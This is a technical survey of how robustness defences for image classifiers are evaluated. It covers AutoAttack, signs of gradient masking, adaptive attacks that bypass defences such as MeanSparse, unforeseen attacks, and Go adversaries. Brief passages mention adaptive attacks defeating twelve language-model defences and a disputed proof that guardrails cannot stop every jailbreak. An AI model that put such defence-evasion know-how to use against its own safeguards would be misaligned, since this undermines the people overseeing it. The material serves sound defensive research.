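Comparing a network with its previous version shows what an update changed, but not whether the network was good to begin with. To judge that, a developer can compare its clean accuracy with that of an ordinary network of the same design, run a strong standard attack within the perturbation limit used in training, and then design an attack against this particular defence. Kinds of attack not used in training need separate tests.

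### An ordinary network for comparison

Bunzel (2026) points out in *VanillaBench* that a clean accuracy of 84% could represent a loss of 2 points or of 10, and that papers on robustness rarely give the figure needed to tell which. The best comparison is with a network of the same design, trained on the same data and schedule but without attacks. Since ten-step adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training, training this second network adds only about 11% to the computation. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is to compare the rate of needless refusals before and after adversarial training.

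Published baselines are less reliable because they can differ for the same network. For WideResNet-28-10, a common network for CIFAR-10, the public leaderboard RobustBench lists an ordinary version with a clean accuracy of 94.78%, while Bunzel uses 96.0%. One of the best robust versions has 92.44% clean accuracy, which is 2.3 or 3.6 points lower depending on the baseline. Its robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 is 67.31%, compared with zero for the ordinary version. If all mistakes are equally bad, the robust version is the better choice once more than about 3% to 5% of images are attacked in this way.

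### AutoAttack

The usual standard attack is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It runs four attacks and counts an image as a success for the network only if the image survives all of them. Nobody has to tune it, which removes one common reason for weak tests. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) names the four parts:

1. **APGD-CE** is PGD on the usual classification loss, with a step size that adjusts itself. When progress stalls, it halves the step and goes back to the best point so far.
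2. **APGD-DLR** is the same search with a different loss.
3. **FAB** looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer.
4. **Square** changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's outputs, so useless gradients can't stop it.

The second loss deals with a simple way in which gradients can vanish. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 4 and two wrong classes scores of 2 and 0. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the network's answers. But the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to the probability of a wrong class, which is now about e^(−200). Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores that as zero, and PGD stops moving. The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) is, in its basic form,

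−(correct score − best wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

This is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 0) = −0.5 before the multiplication and −0.5 after it, so the attack still has a slope to follow.

AutoAttack is slow, so Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their scaling laws to results from a 40-step PGD attack, which takes much less computation and gives accuracies about one point higher than AutoAttack does. PGD is good enough for monitoring a run, but not for a final score, since the gap between the two attacks was about 16 points for RoCL. Shortened versions of AutoAttack can also give higher scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out the FAB attack, which barely lowered the accuracy of the paper's networks, and uses a quarter of the test images. Its scores are about half a point above the leaderboard's.

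### Signs of gradient masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the 2018 paper that broke Defense-GAN, lists several signs that a network has spoiled an attack's gradients without becoming robust:

- One-step attacks do more damage than many-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks do more damage than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some images.
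- Random changes find failures that the gradient attack misses.
- Raising the budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

In each case, an attack with an advantage does no better than one without it, or an attack fails where success should be certain. For example, an attacker allowed to change an image without limit can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck. If the attack still fails, the problem is in its search. Defense-GAN showed the second sign, and the tests of routed CLIP modules described in the last section showed the first.

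A network can pass all these checks and still have misleading gradients. After catastrophic overfitting, PGD does far more damage than the one-step attack, as it should, so the first sign is absent. *Auto-ART* (2026) includes an automatic test that detected 11 of 12 known cases of masking, although 12 cases are too few to estimate precisely how often it would miss one.

### Adaptive attacks

AutoAttack is the same for every network, so a defence can defeat it by accident. To build an adaptive attack, a developer studies the defence's design, looks for the step that stops gradients from getting through, and works around it.

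The highest AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which adds an operation before each activation function in a network that has already had adversarial training. The operation replaces any internal value close to its channel's average with that average. If the average is 0 and the cut-off is 0.2, a value of 0.15 becomes 0, while 0.21 passes through unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information but give an attacker something to exploit. Adding the operation to the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% and barely changed clean accuracy.

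But inside that band the output is constant, so its gradient is zero. An attack therefore gets no signal to push 0.15 up to 0.21, even when doing so could help it. The same zero gradient would stop the network from learning, so Amini and colleagues add the operation only after training. They choose the cut-off that gives the best measured robustness, which may favour values that hide gradients well.

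The workaround is to run the real operation forwards but compute gradients as if it were not there. This cut accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the network that Amini and colleagues started from. RobustBench lists three other defences whose AutoAttack score was more than a point too high:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Strongest known attack | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
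| MeanSparse, on another network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | not listed |

Wherever the original network is on the list, the addition lowered its score. The third defence failed against an attack built on the original network and then tried on the modified one, an easy test that any developer who modifies an existing network can repeat. The fourth failed mainly because the Square attack was run 30 times instead of once.

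These are four of the 98 entries, so AutoAttack is usually close to the best known result, although nobody has tried a tailored attack on every entry. RobustBench also excludes the hardest cases, because it normally accepts only defences that have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop when classifying an image. Defence-GAN's random starts and repeated gradient steps would break two of these rules.

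A proof avoids the problem by setting a minimum robust accuracy that no attack within the budget can undercut. For one small network on the leaderboard, the provable robust accuracy is 32.24% and the accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the true robust accuracy lies between them. This guarantee comes with a large loss of accuracy on clean inputs, where the network reaches only 44.73%.

### Testing at more than one budget

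Two networks with the same robust accuracy at 8/255 can differ widely at other perturbation sizes. Suppose the smallest perturbations that fool one network on five images are 2, 5, 9, 12 and 15, in units of 1/255, and those for another network are 6, 7, 9, 9 and 10. Both have 60% robust accuracy at 8/255. At 4/255 the first has 80% and the second 100%, while at 11/255 the first has 40% and the second zero.

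In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) recommend measuring the whole curve, using attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each image. When they varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking, but with the ℓ∞ limit, only one pair swapped places above the usual budget.

They also criticise AutoAttack because its results don't show how close it comes to the worst case. They estimated the worst case by running a large pool of attacks and taking the best result for each image. Measured over the whole curve, AutoAttack achieved at least 98.3% of the pool's effect on every network with the ℓ∞ limit, but only 93.7% on one network with the ℓ2 limit. Their own selection of attacks did at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of 13 new networks for ℓ∞ and on 12 of 13 for ℓ2. Developers therefore have little to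 gain from replacing AutoAttack if they train with an ℓ∞ limit, but more if they train with an ℓ2 limit. The pool could still miss failures that all its attacks are bad at finding.

### Measuring an encoder without labels

An encoder has no answers to get wrong, so most researchers put a classifier on top and test that. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, instead compare distances between embeddings:

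- The **quantile** of an attack is the share of random pairs of clean images whose embeddings are no farther apart than an attacked image's embedding is from its original.
- **Breakaway risk** is the chance that an attacked image's embedding is closer to that of a randomly chosen other image than to that of its own original.
- **Nearest-neighbour accuracy** is the share of attacked images whose original is still the closest image in the whole collection.
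- **Overlap risk** concerns two images, each altered to resemble the other. It is the chance that their embeddings pass each other.
- The **adversarial margin** is the distance still separating the altered pair, divided by the distance between the two clean images. It is negative when they overlap.

For example, suppose the embeddings of a cat and a dog are 10 apart, and an attack can move each one 4 towards the other. The disguised dog is then 6 from the original cat, and the disguised cat is 4 from it. The two have not passed each other, and the margin is (6 − 4)/10, or 20%. If the attack could move each by 7, they would pass each other, and the margin would be (3 − 7)/10, or −40%.

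Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested six encoders trained without labels and found that none was best on every measure. AMDIM, for example, had the lowest overlap risk (34.3%) but the highest breakaway risk (0.414%). The results also depended heavily on the number of attack steps. With an attack budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), the median quantile for the encoder PixPro was 14% after five steps and 99.9% after fifty.

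Nearest-neighbour accuracy was almost zero for all six encoders, even though their breakaway risk was below half a percent. Breakaway risk is the chance that a single randomly chosen image is closer to the attacked embedding than the original is. With a risk of 0.25% and a collection of 10,000 images, about 25 images on average are closer. Nearest-neighbour accuracy is therefore the more useful measure for a developer who wants to use the encoder for image search.

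They then fine-tuned the MoCo v2 encoder against three label-free attacks. One moves an image's embedding towards a chosen target, another moves it away from its original position, and the third raises the contrastive loss. The table also gives the success rate of an impersonation attack, which alters an image of a cat until its embedding resembles a dog's (or the reverse) to fool a classifier the attacker has no access to.

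| Measure | Original | Towards a target | Away from original | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakaway risk | 0.254% | 0.049% | 0.001% | 0.000% |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 0.0% | 17.0% | 35.6% | 64.4% |
| Overlap risk | 91.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Median adversarial margin | −16.5% | 61.5% | 67.5% | 76.0% |
| Impersonation, 3 steps | 34.2% | 18.9% | 15.7% | 15.2% |
| Impersonation, 50 steps | 76.4% | 76.2% | 71.8% | 71.9% |
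| Clean accuracy on ImageNet | 67% | 60% | 60% | 57% |

Every label-free measure improved greatly, yet a 50-step impersonation attack worked nearly as often as before. The cat and dog example suggests why. With a margin of 20% the two embeddings don't overlap, but if the classifier's boundary is only 3 away from the cat's embedding, an attack that moves the embedding by 4 can still cross it. Petrov and Kwiatkowska note that the successful images showed more visible distortion after fine-tuning, so a person might catch them. The label-free measures are useful for comparing encoders before anyone has chosen a task, but once there is a task, the developer also has to test the classifier by attacking it.

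### What robustness costs across the field

Bunzel compares the clean accuracy of all 186 robust models on RobustBench with that of ordinary models. These are the average differences in percentage points:

| Data and budget | Models | Matching design | Exact matches only | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | −7.59 | −7.92 | −12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 20 | −3.50 | −4.04 | −7.71 |
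| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | −17.47 | −13.96 | −29.47 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | −8.52 | −8.52 | −17.88 |

For about half the models, nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same design, so Bunzel used the accuracy of a related network. This matters most on CIFAR-100, where only ten matches are exact.

The averages overstate how much accuracy someone starting now would lose, because they include models from as far back as 2018. The ten most robust models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, compared with 87.49% for all 98. On ImageNet, the average for robust models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. But Bunzel's ImageNet baselines use an older training recipe, which makes the loss look smaller. The older recipe may also explain why one robust ImageNet model was 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary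 counterpart.

Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust model on CIFAR-10, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Under the strongest known attacks, the unmodified network of Bartoldson and colleagues is the most robust, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. RobustBench has no models newer than 2024.

### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

In 2019, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued that robustness can require giving up some accuracy, and constructed a case where it does. In a version with numbers chosen for convenience, every input has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. It also has 100 weak features, each of which is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 0.3 in the direction of the class.

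A classifier that averages the weak features is right 99.9% of the time, because the noise mostly cancels out. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.6 turns every shift of 0.3 into a shift of −0.3, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. The attacker can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

No classifier can combine 99% clean accuracy with high robust accuracy. To reach 99% clean accuracy, it has to be right on at least four-fifths of the 5% of inputs whose strong feature is misleading, which requires following their weak features. When an attacker reverses the weak features of an input whose strong feature is correct, the result looks exactly like an input from the other class whose strong feature is misleading. The classifier therefore gets at least four-fifths of these attacked inputs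 wrong, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%.

The argument is sound, but it may not apply to photographs. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images from different classes always differ by more than 16/255 in at least one pixel value. Some function therefore classifies all of those images correctly under every attack of up to 8/255. The difficulty may be learning one that also works on new images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* proves, for linear regression, that training on altered inputs can reduce clean accuracy even when a single model could predict both clean and altered inputs perfectly, and that unlabelled data can prevent the loss.

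In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), Tianyu Pang and colleagues instead attribute the drop in accuracy to the definition of robustness. They argue that the usual loss function keeps the network's output too constant around each image. Their best network on the leaderboard has 89.01% clean accuracy and 63.35% robust accuracy, so a better definition has not eliminated the drop in practice.

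The leaderboard's history supports the limited-data explanation. The network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% under AutoAttack. The WideResNet-28-10 mentioned earlier, which is smaller but trained with 20 million synthetic images, has 92.44% and 67.31%. Since both figures rose, most of the early loss in clean accuracy can't have been necessary for that level of robustness. Developers can also combine networks. *MixedNUTS* (2024) mixes a robust classifier with an ordinary one and reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, but it has to run both. A developer with a fixed network and dataset still faces the trade-off, as the balance factor in TRADES shows.

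### A ceiling near 90%

More computation raises robust accuracy only slightly. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the best accuracy under AutoAttack grew in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.01. Ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by about 1.02, which would take a network from 70% to between 71% and 72%.

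Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula that also allows for a limit:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays the same. Better synthetic images lower both B and E, but even with perfect ones, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs current in 2024. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations. An extrapolation across nine powers of ten is only a rough guide, but it suggests that adding computation alone is an impractical way to approach the limit.

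People seem to have a similar limit. On average, the three human raters correctly labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images that fooled this network. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the 727 invalid images, which no longer fit their labels. On 39% of these, most of the raters made the same mistake as the network.

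The match between the two figures of 90% is striking, but the second figure is not very reliable. The raters, all members of the research team, mislabelled more than a tenth of the same pictures even before any attack, so some of the pictures were hard to recognise anyway. The attack also targeted the network, so the study can't show how well people would do against an attack aimed at them.

Leaving out invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so invalid images don't explain why networks trail people.

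### Robust classifiers don't sort images as people do

A robust classifier ignores many changes that people ignore. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested whether four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers had also learned human categories. They generated 1,008 images by searching a GAN's inputs for pictures that one classifier confidently placed in one class and another classifier in a different class. Sixty people then chose between the two classes.

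On images made so that two classifiers would disagree, each classifier agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The majority vote of other people predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Because the two classifiers always disagree on these images, their agreement with people has to average 50%. One of the four classifiers could still have agreed with people well over half the time, but none did.

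The stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these classifiers agreed with people no more often than the rest did.

Adversarial training controls a network's answers only within the perturbation budget around its training images, and these unusual pictures lie well outside it. High robust accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier will sort such pictures. A developer who needs the classifier to agree with people on them has to test that directly.

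## Attacks that were not in the training

A developer can search thoroughly within one perturbation budget and still leave a network open to other attacks, such as tilting the picture or covering it with faint snow. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of online advertisers who alter pixels in their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

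### Why protection stays local

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the points its attack reaches. The min-max objective does not constrain the network's behavior outside the region the attack is allowed to search.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found a clear case in a digit classifier trained against pixel changes of up to 0.3. Most pixels in these images are 0. The first layer of the network had learned filters that return a multiple of

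max(0, x − 0.3),

where x is a pixel value. An attacker who can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 can't activate such a filter. But an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 2 can turn four black pixels fully white, because √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. Under ℓ2 attacks, the network's accuracy was 11.3%.

The same filters also hid the weakness. A filter's output is constant below 0.3, so its gradient there is zero and gives PGD no information that a larger change would help. The network looked robust to gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, and only attacks that relied on its answers exposed the weakness. Testing robustness to an unseen type of attack therefore requires a version that works without gradients.

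### When two threat models conflict

Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for some data, no classifier can resist two attacks at once. Their proof covers the kind of data in Tsipras and colleagues' example, where one strong feature (+1 or −1) matches the class 95% of the time and 100 noisy weak features are each shifted by 0.3 towards the class.

One attacker may change every feature by up to 0.6 (an ℓ∞ limit). The other may make changes that add up to 2 (an ℓ1 limit), which is just enough to flip the strong feature. Two simple classifiers have opposite weaknesses:

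| Classifier uses | ℓ∞ limit of 0.6 | ℓ1 limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 0% |
| Average of the weak features | 0.1% | 99.7% |

No classifier can do well against both attacks. If the first attacker shifts every weak feature of a class +1 input by −0.6, the weak features look like those of class −1, while the strong feature still looks like class +1. If the second attacker flips the strong feature of a class −1 input, the result has the same distribution. The classifier can't tell the two cases apart, so its error rates on them sum to at least 100%. The same holds with the classes swapped. The average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than giving the same answer every time.

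Tramèr and Boneh prove a slightly weaker result for pixel changes combined with small rotations and shifts. They warn that the data in their proofs are much simpler than real images, so the proofs don't show that the same conflict exists for photographs. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the conflict was milder.

### ImageNet-UA

Kang and colleagues built the ImageNet-UA benchmark to measure robustness to attacks that a developer did not foresee. They adversarially trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, using eight attacks at a range of strengths. Three of the attacks limit pixel changes with the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. The others warp the image (Elastic), alter its compressed form (JPEG), or add fog, snow or striped noise (Gabor). Each attack uses gradients to choose its details, such as the brightness of each snowflake. The most damaging snow was fainter than random snow.

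The score for one attack is

100 × (sum of the network's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies),

where both sums run over six sizes of the attack, and the best accuracies come from networks trained on that same attack. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as if its developer had foreseen the attack. Using several sizes matters, because one network trained with an ℓ2 limit seemed to resist small warps but failed against large ones.

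The last column below averages the scores for the six attacks other than ℓ∞ and ℓ2:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 2400/255 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

A developer who ran only the usual ℓ∞ test would choose the network trained at 16/255, which does worse on unseen attacks than the one trained at 4/255. The best ℓ2 network beats every ℓ∞ network on unseen attacks. The ℓ2 limit used to train it comes to about 6/255 per pixel value when spread evenly over a full-size image. An ℓ2 limit also allows large changes in a few places, which may be why this training works better against unseen attacks.

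Some of the gain is possible without adversarial training. A ResNet-50 trained normally on all of ImageNet scored 13.2 on unseen attacks. AugMix, which mixes simple random alterations into the training images, raised this to 23.2 and slightly improved clean accuracy.

In a 2023 version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the collection to 19 attacks. Eight of them form the main test, including new ones that overlay wood grain or coloured polygons (Kaleidoscope). The rules forbid a developer to train on the test attacks or to block gradients. The score is now the plain average of the accuracies under the eight attacks. These are some of the results on ImageNet:

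| Network | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Average, unseen | Worst, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no attacks | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no attacks | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no attacks | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

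DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels or attacks, has the best average and the best worst case. But it is larger than the ViT-base network and learned from far more images, so this result doesn't show that label-free training is itself a defence. The ViT-base network also keeps a slightly larger share of its clean accuracy (34% against 32%). Still, the comparison shows that a good score under the ℓ∞ test is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good score on unseen attacks.

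The averages combine very different results. Accuracy for the ViT-base network ranges from 52.6% under the JPEG attack to 8.1% under Kaleidoscope. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used to test RoCL were milder unseen attacks than these, since they still changed pixel values directly and by a limited amount.

### Training on several attacks at once

The obvious way to widen coverage is to train on more attacks. Tramèr and Boneh run every attack on each image, then train either on the average loss or only on the attacked version with the highest loss. They tried this on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and one other attack. The table gives the share of images that survived both attacks in each pair:

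| Training | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | ℓ∞ and rotation or shift |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other attack only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both, average loss | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Both, highest loss | 61.1% | 65.7% |

Training on both attacks works much better than training on either one, but it still loses a little accuracy. Separate networks reached 71.0% under the ℓ∞ attack and 66.2% under the ℓ1 attack, so a single network could have reached 66.2% against both if the two defenses did not conflict.

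Handwritten digits were harder. Networks trained separately on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks resisted them well, but a network trained on all three resisted them only about half the time. It had learned the same threshold filters as before, which protected against the ℓ∞ attack but only hid the gradients from the other two. Training on an attack therefore doesn't guarantee protection even against that attack.

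An attacker can also combine changes. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker use part of the allowed change for a rotation or shift and the rest for pixel changes. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one kind of change to 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. On digits, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

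The compute these methods need grows in proportion to the number of attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) merges the attacks into one search, which tries a step under each limit and keeps the step that raises the loss most.

Training on more attacks helps much less against attacks that were not in the training. When Kang and colleagues trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together, the score against unseen attacks rose only from 50.7 to 50.9, and the training took twice the computation. Those two attacks are closely related, so this is a weak test of whether variety helps. In language models, training on the varied rewrites in CHASE did help against several other jailbreaks.

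### Perceptual distance

Instead of listing attacks, a developer can try to describe everything that leaves the picture looking the same. In 2021, Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi proposed perceptual adversarial training, which replaces the limit on pixel changes with a limit on

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖,

where φ(x) is a list of rescaled values from the hidden layers of an image network. Shifting a striped shirt by one pixel can change many pixel values by a large amount, but it barely changes what such layers respond to. A perceptual limit can therefore include small shifts, warps and colour changes that an ℓ∞ limit excludes.

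This region has no simple shape, so the program can't just clip an image back into it. One of their attacks instead maximises

L(f(x′), y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε),

which charges the attacker for any distance beyond the budget.

They tested the resulting networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 against five kinds of attack, none of which perceptual training had used. The share of images these networks classified correctly under all five attacks was more than twice that of the next best network. They also asked people to judge altered images, and the distance agreed well with those judgements.

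The distance comes from a neural network, however, so it can have blind spots. Some realistic attacks are also easy to see. Falling snow may put an image of a dog outside the perceptual budget, even though a person can still easily recognise the dog. The distance needs no labels, so it could also limit an attack on an encoder's embedding. It should then come from a different network, because limiting changes to the encoder's own hidden layers may prevent most of the movement in the embedding that the attack is meant to cause.

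### Penalties on variation

Sihui Dai, Saeed Mahloujifar and Prateek Mittal proposed a penalty in 2022 that aims to make robustness extend beyond the training region. The variation of a network h is the average over images of

max over x₁, x₂ in the region of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖.

The variation penalty compares two altered images, whereas the penalty used in continual robust training compares an altered image with the clean one. Suppose one change moves the output by 0.4 in one direction and another moves it by 0.6 in the opposite direction. The largest distance from the clean output is 0.6, and the variation is 1.0. The variation can never exceed twice that largest distance, so the two penalties are closely related.

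Low variation across the unseen attack's region provably limits how much worse the loss can get under that attack. The developer can measure variation only in the training region, so the argument depends on how variation in the two regions is related. If the network is close to linear, a budget 1.5 times as large multiplies the variation by about 1.5, so reducing variation in the smaller region also reduces it in the larger one. A colour shift may move the image in directions not covered in training, where this relationship could be weak or absent.

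Despite this caveat, the penalty improved robustness to several unforeseen attacks, and it worked best when combined with perceptual adversarial training. The related penalty in continual robust training also gave a network some robustness to a spatial attack before the network had trained on that attack. Neither penalty requires labels.

### Go programs and other moving targets

Go should be well suited to adversarial training. The rules define failure exactly, and a program can generate unlimited games without human labels and already trains by playing against an opponent. KataGo, which learned by playing itself, is far stronger than the best human players.

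In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against a superhuman version. The attacker generally plays Go poorly. In its best-known strategy, the cyclic attack, it gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. People can also learn the strategy and beat KataGo.

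Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024):

1. KataGo's developers had added positions from known cyclic attacks to its training games. A newly trained attacker won 91% of games against this version.
2. Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. A new attacker then won 81% of games.
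3. They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different design, and trained it from scratch. The attacker won 78% of games.

Some of the defences worked against the attacks they had trained on. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were also cyclic, so the defended programs had learned to recognise particular versions of the attack without learning to judge the danger to any ring. Developers can't assume that training on a few attacks of one kind protects against all attacks of that kind.

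Similarly, in October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attackers had defeated twelve published defences for language models. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

### Is some vulnerability unavoidable?

Several proofs show that, if the data are spread out in a certain way, then for any classifier that makes a few mistakes, almost every input is close to one it gets wrong. Alhussein Fawzi, Hamza Fawzi and Omar Fawzi published a well-known version in 2018.

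Suppose an input consists of 3,072 independent random numbers, each from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Its length is then about √3072, or 55. Suppose also that a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong. A theorem about the normal distribution shows that the share of inputs within a distance t of some mistake is at least

Φ(t − 2.33),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and −2.33 is the point below which 1% of it lies. At a distance of 2.33, the share is at least 50%. At 4.65, it is at least 99%. An attacker can therefore defeat the classifier on nearly every input by a change of about 8% of the input's length. Better accuracy helps surprisingly little, since reducing the error to one in a million only increases the first distance from 2.33 to 4.75.

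The result assumes that the classifier makes some mistakes, that the attacker can move in any direction, and that the data fill the space as these random numbers do. Fawzi and colleagues extend it to images that a smooth generator makes from normally distributed numbers. It is an open question whether photographs are similar enough to these images for the result to apply, and Tramèr and Boneh caution that results about such simple distributions need not mean that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

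### NIST's proof and its advice

A different kind of impossibility argument appeared in Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. Vassilev works at the US standards agency NIST, which announced the result in June 2026 as a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. It adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, in a form due to Gregory Chaitin:

1. Take any checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it.
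2. For a prompt x that the policy forbids, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
3. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer. With no limit on the length of prompts, there are infinitely many forbidden ones, so the statement is true for some of them.
4. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts the statement.
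5. This program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n. If n is a million, that is 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, it is far shorter than n but outputs x, which contradicts the statement.

For large n, then, the checker can never verify a statement of this kind, even though many of them are true.

Vassilev's proof doesn't establish that some prompt will always get through. The unverifiable statement concerns how complex a prompt is, not whether it is harmful, and a filter can block a prompt without determining its complexity. Vassilev takes x from the prompts that the policy already blocks. A system that refused every prompt would be useless, but no jailbreak would work on it, and the proof is consistent with such a system.

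The version for prompts of limited length has another gap. If short programs can produce every forbidden prompt, the statement in step 2 is false for all of those prompts. Vassilev counts this as satisfying the theorem, although the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify.

NIST's practical advice is sound for other reasons. It recommends constant testing by red teams (people who look for attacks before real attackers do), continuous updates against the prompts they find, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks too expensive for attackers. The Go programs, the twelve published defences and the retests of Gemini 2.5 all support this approach, because each defence looked better against old attacks than against new ones.

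In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition of its taxonomy of attacks and mitigations. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and how to mitigate them, and is open for comments until December 18. Vassilev is one of its five authors.

### How much data robust learning needs

Even when an attack is known, a network may resist it on the training images but fail on new ones. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that in the worst case robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning.

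Their result concerns a family of classifiers with VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. If some classifier in the family makes no mistakes even under attack, then the number of examples needed for a robust error of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, is proportional to

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε.

Halving the error takes twice as many examples. If no classifier in the family is perfect, the number of examples needed to get within ε of the best one's error is proportional to 1/ε², so halving the gap takes four times as many. The best earlier bounds that hold for every kind of attack could grow exponentially with d.

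Ordinary adversarial training doesn't achieve this in general. Work from 2019 showed that picking the classifier with the fewest robust mistakes on the training data can fail, even when a perfect classifier exists. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead train classifiers on many random subsets of the data, including each example in a subset with probability one half, and let the classifiers vote.

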